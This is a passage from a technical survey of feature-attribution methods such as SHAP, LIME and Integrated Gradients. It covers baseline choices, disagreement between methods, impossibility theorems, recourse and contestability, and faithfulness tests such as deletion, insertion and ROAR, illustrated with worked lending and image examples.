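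Using the training data as the baseline means averaging over many comparisons. The scores then add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which can differ from the prediction for the average input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The output for the average input is 1, but the average output is 0, so the person's only feature scores 1 against the average input and 2 against the distribution.

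Kumar and colleagues also point out that the average prediction may be a poor baseline. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, nobody receives an average such as 0.5, so few people would ask why they did not get it.

A distribution can also give equal inputs unequal scores. For example, a lender might add up the incomes of two joint applicants who earn the same. If first-named applicants in its records earn more on average than second-named ones, the second applicant's income gets the higher score. Janzing and colleagues defend such results, arguing that a value farther from its average moves the prediction farther from the average.

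### Replacing a missing feature or inferring it

To compute a Shapley value, software needs the model's output when it "knows" only the features in a set S. Most models cannot run with blanks, so something has to fill the gaps. *Independent replacement* fills them with values from the data without regard to the known features. *Conditioning* fills them with values that are typical of cases sharing the known features:

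$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here x_S stands for the known values and X with the subscript S̄ for the features outside S. The two formulas agree when the features are independent, but real features rarely are. Consider 100 past applicants:

| | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 40 | 10 |
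| Low income | 10 | 40 |

The model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores the district. An applicant with a high income lives in the poor district.

| Known features | Independent replacement | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| District | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for income** | **0.5** | **0.65** |
| **Score for district** | **0** | **−0.15** |

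As with the two identical features earlier, conditioning gives a score to a feature the model never uses. Learning the district first lowers the expected output by 0.3, because only 10 of the 50 people there have high incomes, and learning it second changes nothing, so the chart shows the district counting against the applicant.

Janzing and colleagues reject conditioning with a causal argument that separates a person's real attributes from the numbers fed into the algorithm. A person's real district and income may influence each other, but in the algorithm the inputs cause the output, and setting one input leaves the others unchanged. They conclude that to measure an input's effect, one should set it and draw the rest from their usual joint distribution, which is independent replacement. The argument does not depend on a theory of how the real attributes affect one another.

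Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning and used independent replacement as an approximation in KernelSHAP, their general-purpose version. Contrary to a common view, Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right definition and that attempts to "improve" it make it worse. They tested both versions on linear models, taking a feature's weight times its distance from the average as the correct score, and independent replacement came closer. But on a linear model, independent replacement produces exactly that score, apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore measure how far conditioning departs from the formula and cannot show which definition is better.

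Relabelling the table shows the case for conditioning. Suppose the model uses only the district and ignores ethnic group. Four fifths of one group live in the rich district, as does one fifth of the other. By the same arithmetic, conditioning gives ethnicity −0.15 for a member of the second group who lives in the rich district, while independent replacement gives it zero. An auditor might welcome the conditional result, because a lender can discriminate through neighbourhood without ever recording ethnicity.

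Independent replacement also creates impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing that feature independently breaks the relationship, so the scores depend on how the model behaves on kinds of inputs that were absent from its training data. They cite a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness. In the attack, a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates, so its explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

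Conditioning also has drawbacks. It requires an estimate for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n features, and the results depend on which columns the analyst includes. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features, each averaging zero, with values 2 and 3, the output is 6 and each feature gets 3. If the analyst then adds an exact copy of the second feature to the data, the first feature comes second or last in four of the six possible orders. Each time, it raises the expected output from 0 to 6, so its score rises to 4, while the second feature and its copy get 1 each. The second feature's share has fallen from a half to a third, even counting the copy, although the model's predictions are the same.

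If the analyst knows which features cause which, asymmetric Shapley values can average only over orders that put causes before effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using independent replacement by default and discussing conditioning when features have a meaningful structural link. That is sensible if the user wants to know what the model does with its inputs, but an audit for proxies needs conditioning or a separate test.

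### Shapley values as a measure of importance

Kumar and colleagues raise objections that hold even when features are independent and the two definitions coincide. For example, if a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets 1/d of the output. With inputs of 100 and 0.01, both features score ½, although one is ten thousand times larger. They trace this to the linearity axiom, which makes sense for models that add up separate effects but is less intuitive for other models.

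Another objection is that attributions can mislead people about what to change. In the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², a person with x = 1 has a positive score of 2 and an above-average x, and might conclude that raising x would help. But the output is already at its maximum, so any change in x lowers it. Choosing a more desirable baseline does not solve the problem, because a Shapley value averages many changes, most of which the person could not make.

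*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. The paper proves that for functions of yes-or-no variables, irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. A small example with numerical outputs shows how this can happen. A model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 2 if x₂ = 1 and −2 if x₂ = 0. All four inputs are equally likely, so the average output is ½. At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1½ to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, which is 0, so x₂ gets the whole ½ difference between the prediction and the average output.

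A user who sees a bar of length zero will probably read it as "this did not matter". A defender can answer that the Shapley value correctly divides the difference from the average and was never meant to identify what guarantees a prediction, but that does not prevent the misreading. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit only narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

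### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much these choices matter on real data. In the 2024 journal version, they compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, using six models and four datasets: criminal risk scores (COMPAS), German credit records, news articles and photographs. They ran the sampling methods until more samples hardly changed the scores, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement between methods.

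On a neural network for the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs of methods placed the same word at the same rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Scoring regions rather than pixels may not account for the whole gap, because the methods also differed.

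The study gives no single overall figure. It treats a rank correlation below 0.50 as meaningful disagreement, which may be where Sarpong and Commey got the "median below 0.5" that they attribute to it.

On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was weak. Some of the disagreement arises because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure the effect of a small change in a feature, whereas the other two also multiply by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

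Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people with data science experience, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, five pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. They picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the responses show how people handle conflict but don't measure how often it arises. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). One participant preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad because of "the paper and axioms".

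Of 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. Choosing by intuition is especially risky for debugging, because it favours explanations that confirm what the developer already believes.

Later work has tried to reduce the disagreement or diagnose it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective. This gives users fewer conflicts to resolve, but two methods that agree can both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey instead propose checking, in order, whether the methods explain the same output in the same units, whether they share a baseline and a treatment of missing features, and how large their approximation errors are. They count the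 disagreement as substantive only if all of these match.

### Choosing the units

A single method can give a feature different scores when the analyst redefines that feature. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that sorting a numerical feature such as age into bands shifts its SHAP scores, even when the classifier is held fixed and its predictions are almost identical. The shift exceeded KernelSHAP's sampling noise, while LIME's scores mostly moved no more than they did between repeated runs. The quality score that LIME displays by default, which measures how well its linear model fits, stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, so a user watching it would not have noticed any change.

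In text, the smallest available unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. Scoring tokens avoids deciding in advance which phrases matter, but it can split a meaning across several scores. In "the view made it worth it", none of the last four words expresses the praise alone. Long documents also contain thousands of tokens, so estimating Shapley values takes a lot of computation. Larger groups of tokens require less computation and are often easier to read, but they can hide which part of a sentence mattered. Adding up the members' scores also doesn't always give the group's score, as the copied feature showed.

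*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups of words themselves. The tool removes groups from a prompt, asks a language model for ten answers to each altered version, and computes KernelSHAP scores from the share of answers that meet a chosen test. In the paper's example, a customer dislikes raw meat, and GPT-4o mini advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences highlighted the two relevant sentences. The user then isolated phrases such as "signature and only dish", which showed more precisely which words mattered, and the explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

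In the first of the user study's two stages, six people with machine-learning experience and four novices made explanations for five kinds of task, including sentiment analysis and questions that require combining several facts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated the tool 5.0 for ease of use and the novices rated it 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the language model, with average ratings of 5.8 and 6.3.

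In the second stage, four experts each looked at ten sets of three explanations and picked the most helpful one in each set. They chose the human-made version 64% of the time. They chose the version from MExGen, which refines its groups automatically, 28% of the time, and the version from PartitionSHAP, another automatic method, 8% of the time. The human-made groups did best on questions that combine facts (75%) but tied with PartitionSHAP on finding errors in prompts.

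These percentages are rough because there were only four judges, and they measure preference. Nobody tested whether the preferred explanations helped the experts predict the model's answers. Users who can redraw groups can also keep redrawing them until the explanation matches their expectations. The fidelity score is meant to guard against this, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the check is somewhat circular, since both the explanation and the score come from removing text.

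### What to disclose

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions:

1. the model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a raw score
2. the features, any grouping, and any processing before display
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the treatment of missing features
5. the path, or the method of sampling feature sets
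6. the axioms that hold and those that fail
7. the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures likely to apply

One worked example is a credit model with 14 features, explained against 1,000 reference records with independent replacement. Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect.

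Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist for authors and reviewers, but did not test it on users. A developer can use all ten items, while a loan applicant has little use for random seeds but needs the output, the units, the comparison and the main limitation in plain words. The note under the refused applicant's chart could read: "Your score was 0.22. The average applicant's was 0.62, and approval requires 0.50. Your debt accounts for 0.20 of the gap from the average. Reducing it to the average would not be enough for approval."

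## Testing whether the formal properties answer a user's question

People often read an attribution as the answer to a "what if" question. A refused applicant who sees a negative score for income wants to know whether a higher income would help. A hospital that sees a score near zero for a watermark on an X-ray may conclude that the model ignores the watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge which entry requirements a cancer trial could drop. They took a value close to zero to mean that the requirement had no effect on the trial's survival results.

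Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity do not justify such readings. A user who relies only on the attribution from any method with both properties, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

### The question as a choice between two curves

Suppose feature j of an input x varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ while the other features stay fixed. The model's output then follows one of two curves, g₀ or g₁, and the user has to decide which. For recourse, where someone wants to change an outcome, g₀ might fall and g₁ might rise. For a spurious feature, g₀ is flat and g₁ is not. Real questions are broader, but anyone who can always tell whether the output rises or falls can also tell a particular rising curve from a particular falling one.

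The user sees only the attribution a(f), and applies some rule h that turns it into a probability of answering "g₁". The rule may look at the sign, compare the size with a threshold, or toss a coin. If F₀ contains all the models that follow g₀ near x, and F₁ all those that follow g₁, then the two rates that measure the rule's success are

$$\text{true-negative rate}=\min_{f\in F_0}\bigl[1-h(a(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{true-positive rate}=\min_{f\in F_1}h(a(f)).$$

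Both rates are minimums, so they measure a rule's performance on the least favourable model. Strictly, they are infimums, since there may be no single worst model. Classical statistics similarly requires a test to keep its error rate within a set limit whatever the true parameter is. A perfect rule has both rates equal to 1. A rule that ignores the attribution and answers "g₁" with probability p has rates of 1 − p and p, which add up to 1.

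The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the baseline has some chance of lying outside the interval the user asks about. If the baseline is the training data, one suitable example outside the interval is enough. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ near x and continue in straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method and every rule,

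$$\text{true-positive rate}+\text{true-negative rate}\le 1.$$

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a linear method must give each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Any method that satisfies the earlier definitions of completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) is also linear in this sense.

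### Changing the model where the user is not looking

The proof needs only models that use a single feature. For such a model, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. The curve near x determines f(x), but the average also depends on outputs far from x, which the user did not ask about. Changing the slope of the straight lines outside the interval can give the average, and so the attribution, any value without changing the curve near x.

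Suppose x = 1, the baseline is 0 and the user asks about values from 0.8 to 1.2. The three models below all output 1 at the baseline and are linear from 0 to 0.8.

| Model | Formula from 0.8 to 1.2 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling | 2 − x | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule must treat all three models the same way, because each has an attribution of 0. If it outputs "rising" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the third. These probabilities add up to 1, so the minimums over all models add up to at most 1. Showing the user the prediction too would not help here, because all three models make the same prediction.

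The construction can also produce two models that behave identically throughout the interval but receive attributions of 0 and 1,000, so a large score does not guarantee that the model responds to the feature near x.

### The wrong sign on a simple curve

A model does not have to be specially built to cause this problem. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The output at x is 0. The outputs at the two baseline points are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64. Since there is only one feature, completeness leaves a single possible attribution:

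$$a=f(1)-\frac{f(-0.8)+f(0.8)}{2}=0-0.64=-0.64$$

The slope at x is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising the feature raises the output. At x = 1.1, the output is 0.11. The attribution of −0.64 correctly measures how far the prediction lies below the baseline average, but a user who sees the minus sign and lowers the feature to raise the output will lower the output instead. With 0.8 as the only baseline, the attribution would be +0.16, which has the same sign as the slope.

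Bilodeau and colleagues used models of this kind to show that the problem also arises outside worst cases. Let f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. With the same baseline, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens in roughly 31% of draws. In their general result, the error rate is between a quarter and a half for models of the form axⁿ − x and a range of baselines. They assume in the proof that the baseline averages zero, but this condition is missing from the published statement. It matters because with a baseline of 0.8 alone, the signs differ in only about 2% of draws.

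### Trained networks

Training might rarely produce the models that make the theorem true. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in 2022 on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs from CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points, then computed attributions for 20 test inputs per network.

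To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each input with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, the right answer was "yes" if the average output was higher when the feature went up than when it went down, and they predicted "yes" if the attribution exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, the right answer was "yes" if the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases, and they predicted "yes" if the size of the attribution exceeded a threshold. They repeated each test with 40 thresholds.

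SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method performed near chance. Intervals from 1% to 50% of a feature's range gave similar results.

The recourse result has a simpler explanation than the theorem. Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's SHAP score depends on whether the person is above or below the average for that feature. The refused loan applicant has negative scores for income and years in the job, although more of either would raise the output, so a rule based only on the sign is wrong about both and right only about debt. A user who knew the averages could correct for this, but the rule in the experiments did not. The same effect may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the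 baseline was every feature's minimum rather than its average, since no feature can be below its minimum. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the common practice of judging a feature's effect by the sign of its score, and weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information.

The image results also have little bearing on practice. The question was about single pixels, but the SHAP software hid pixels in blocks, and few people want to know what a slightly brighter pixel would do.

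### What a user has to know about the model

The theorem does not apply to simple models. If the user knows that a model is linear, they can calculate a feature's weight from its attribution and its distance from the baseline. A nearby baseline also helps. If the baseline differs from x in only one feature, and by an amount the user cares about, that feature's Integrated Gradients or Shapley score equals the change in the model's output.

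Gradients need a similar condition. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the interval is small enough. But in their proof, how small it must be depends on the model. No single interval works for all differentiable models, because a model can be flat at x and steep right next to it.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models a user considers possible given the prediction, then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of outputs on some random sample of inputs than the full set could. For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. If the model may also have wiggles, however small, the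 gradient at one point can be anything and rules out no behaviour elsewhere. Limiting how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change makes gradients informative again.

SHAP is likewise informative for decision trees up to a known depth and uninformative when the trees can have any depth. This is because SHAP scores at x depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can isolate any finite set of other inputs in tiny boxes and give them any outputs without changing the scores. The result holds even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. A user who knows what an income of €30,000 contributes still can't infer what €31,000 contributes if the function can jump in between. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help.

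These theorems, in a version from November 2026, cover tabular data and concern what a user can rule out with certainty. A developer who only wants likely causes to investigate doesn't need that certainty, and Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may still be useful for exploring data or debugging. Their condition is also easy to meet, since an explanation counts as informative if it excludes any behaviour at all. Someone making a legal or medical decision needs more than that, and would at least have to know how simple the model is, in addition to the scores.

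Dropping completeness does not solve the problem by itself. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who found the usual axioms too restrictive, keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In their simplest version, with two features between 0 and 1, the first feature's score is

$$a_1=\int_0^1 f(x_1,y)\,dy,$$

the average output when the second feature varies freely. If the model uses only the first feature, this equals f(x₁), which is the prediction itself. The user still does not learn whether the output would rise or fall.

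### Asking the model directly

If users want to know what the model does near x, someone can run it there. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a simple procedure for spurious features that changes the feature at random n times within the allowed range and reports a dependence if the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, this never raises a false alarm. The chance of missing a real dependence depends on how narrow the affected region can be, so they assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature. For an effect of at least ε within a distance δ, they give

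$$\text{true-positive rate}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With L = 1, an effect of 1% and a feature change of up to 5%, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations give a true-positive rate above 90%. That is fewer than the roughly 50,000 implied by their SHAP settings for tabular data, which combined 500 sets of features with 100 reference records.

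The figure of 20,000 applies when the effect lies well inside the range. If the effect appears only at the far end, uniform sampling is half as likely to hit it with one feature and about a thousand times less likely with ten. Without the limit L, a changed output would still prove that the model depends on the feature, but no number of unchanged outputs could prove that it does not. Knowing L does not help complete and linear methods. None of the three models in the table above has a slope steeper than 1, yet their attributions are identical.

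*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies direct querying to lending. Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and many list the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. The paper instead defines a feature's *responsiveness* as the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. This requires first specifying which changes are possible. For instance, an applicant's age cannot decrease, and a longer account history also makes the applicant older.

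In one of their small examples, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of ⅔. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0. In a case from a real credit dataset, each of SHAP's top four features either could not be changed by the applicant or would not have led to approval if changed. Querying found the only two features that would have, monthly income and having multiple credit lines.

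Responsiveness scores consider changes to only one feature at a time. If every feature scores zero, the applicant may need to change two things at once, or may have no way to be approved. Cheon and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart and withholding the usual list of reasons from people whose prediction cannot change. When the list of constraints is incomplete, the scores are upper bounds because they may count changes that the person cannot make.

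### Useful advice can have to jump

Another impossibility theorem applies to every attribution method, whatever axioms it satisfies. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a change that the user can make and that improves the outcome enough. They call a method *robust* if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

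Suppose a system approves anyone for whom x² ≥ 1, and users can change x by at most 1. Someone at −0.1 can reach −1 but not 1, so the attribution must be negative to show which direction leads to approval. Someone at 0.1 can reach only 1, so it must be positive. Someone at 0 can reach either, so the attribution can have either sign but cannot be zero. A continuous attribution cannot meet these requirements, because it would have to equal zero somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1.

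Their practical example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If they are almost equally bright, one user should lighten the background, while another user with a nearly identical picture should darken it.

This failure occurs where the best direction switches, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at every input. It is also easier to avoid, because a method can give the person at 0 both options, a solution that Fokkema and colleagues discuss. Someone who values recourse more than stability can use a counterfactual explanation, which gives the closest input with a better outcome, and accept that the advice sometimes changes suddenly. The conflict between recourse and stability is therefore a reason not to penalise a method for every sudden change in its scores.

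### Features that act together

A list with one score per feature also has trouble when features work only in combination. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied this for networks whose predictions are sums of contributions that the network itself reports. They start with all features set to zero, restore the features in a set S, and compare the change in the target function f with the sum of the scores in S:

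$$\text{error}(S)=\Bigl|f(x_S)-f(0)-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Bigr|$$

If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and both features equal 1, restoring either feature alone changes nothing, and restoring both adds 1. For scores a₁ and a₂, the total error over all sets of restored features is |a₁| + |a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂|, which is always at least 1. The Shapley values, ½ and ½, give an error of exactly 1, and so do scores of 0 and 0. If the explanation instead gives a single score of 1 to the pair, counted only when both features are present, the error is zero.

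You et al. proved a lower bound on the total error for sums of two overlapping products, and in their calculations the smallest possible total grows roughly exponentially with the number of features. Much of this growth comes from adding up errors over more sets. For their function with d features, a list of zeros has a total error of 2 × 2^(d/3), spread over 2^d sets, so the average error per set shrinks as d grows. The bound shows that no list of single scores is exact, but not that the typical error is large. You et al. describe the features as correlated, but the proof depends on the function multiplying them, which can also happen with statistically independent features.

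Their more useful, positive result is that a function made up of m products needs at most m groups of features for an exact explanation, provided the groups match the products. The Sum-of-Parts system learns its groups from data. For each input, it chooses up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features, runs an existing model on each group separately and adds up the weighted results to make its own prediction. The group scores therefore add up to that prediction by construction. But the groups and their weights can change with the input, so even with an exact account of one prediction, a user can't tell what would happen if a feature changed.

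### Showing that a decision was wrong

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to contest the decision instead of changing to satisfy the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what popular explanations contribute to such a challenge. The paper uses the lender's own standards, so a refusal is wrong if the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the recorded features, is above the lender's threshold.

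Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. This conflicts with common sense, and the applicant may well be right that the model has made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, if LIME's linear model fits closely enough, the conflict shows that the lender's model estimates the probability wrongly somewhere near the applicant. It does not show that the estimate for the applicant is wrong, or that any decision is. Counterfactuals and *anchors* (simple rules that nearly always lead to the same decision nearby) go slightly further, because they can show that some decision near the applicant is wrong. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender can accept all this and still stand by the refusal.

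Their proofs do not cover SHAP or Integrated Gradients. They discuss a counterfactual version of Shapley values only in a footnote, and reject it because it relies heavily on predictions for inputs far from those of the person concerned. Complete and linear methods have a similar reliance in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. For example, a lender's training procedure might just as well have produced any of ten models, three of which approve the applicant and seven of which refuse. Either approval or refusal is correct, so either the three or the seven are wrong, and a model chosen at random has an estimated chance of at least 30% of being wrong about that person. The estimate assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason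 to prefer the model it chose.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, one retrained network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking faithful to each network has to change when the lender retrains, unless it leaves the two features unranked.

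Incorrect data are another ground for reversal, and direct querying is enough to test it. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that applicants be able to see their recorded data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. If the loan applicant's true debt is €5,000, not €20,000, entering the correct figure raises the score from 0.22 to 0.52, above the approval threshold of 0.50. A lender that trusts its own model then has no reason to uphold the refusal. The third kind of evidence consists of facts that were not among the model's inputs, such as drafts showing that a student accused of cheating wrote the essay. A person has to assess this evidence because the model cannot take it into account.

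Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to all three. They also acknowledge that lenders would have to train several models, answer individual submissions and risk exposing trade secrets through the queries.

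## Measuring faithfulness without people

Running a model on altered inputs can answer a narrow question about one feature of one input. Someone choosing an attribution method needs to know how well its scores reflect what drives the model across many inputs. Researchers have devised several computed metrics to measure this, which are much cheaper than user studies but often give conflicting results.

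### Deleting and inserting features

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised two tests for image classifiers. *Deletion* removes pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good attribution should make the probability fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. *Insertion* starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

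The lender's formula is enough to draw a deletion curve. An applicant with an income of €45,000, debts of €5,000 and 12 years in the job scores 0.89. The attributions are +0.45 for income, +0.24 for years in the job and −0.10 for debt when the baseline is zero, but +0.12 for years in the job, +0.10 for debt and +0.05 for income when the baseline is the average applicant. Both sets of attributions satisfy all the axioms. The tester can likewise replace a removed feature with either zero or the average applicant's value.

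| Order of removal | Replacement | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, years, debt (zero baseline) | zero | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.41** |
| Years, debt, income (average baseline) | zero | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Income, years, debt (zero baseline) | average | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Years, debt, income (average baseline) | average | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | **0.73** |

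The area is the average height of the curve. In the first row, the three segments have average heights of 0.665, 0.32 and 0.25, so the area is 0.41. Each list scores better than the other when the test replaces features with the baseline values used to compute that list. The test measured whether its replacement values matched a list's baseline, and neither list is wrong about the formula.

Changing the pixels of an image can accidentally create evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

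Deletion and insertion scores also depend on the shape of the heatmap. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It favors deletion because that test starts from a real picture and so stays closer to familiar inputs. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse on brain scans. The finer version of its method had the best insertion score of the ten methods tested but did worse than the coarser version on deletion (0.51 against 0.45, where lower is better). The paper suggests that removing scattered pixels damages a scan less than removing a solid block, and it gives insertion more weight. Both arguments are reasonable, but each paper favors the test on which its own method does best.

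Both curves also test only how well a map explains why the model chose a class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, note that a user may instead want to know why the model chose "sports car" rather than "convertible". For such questions, they track the gap between the two classes' probabilities as they remove the highlighted regions.

### Removing features and retraining

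Deletion can also make a model fail because the altered picture is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

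Their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A lower accuracy means that the method found more informative pixels.

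One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. A deliberately backward ranking put those four last. Removing features in that order lowered accuracy early if the model was not retrained, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

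On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did no better than random removal. A version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly on ROAR, using small photographs, and noted the contrast between this result and the axioms the method satisfies.

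These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. If two features carry the same information, the new network can use the second when the first is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and test several levels of removal so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal such duplicates.

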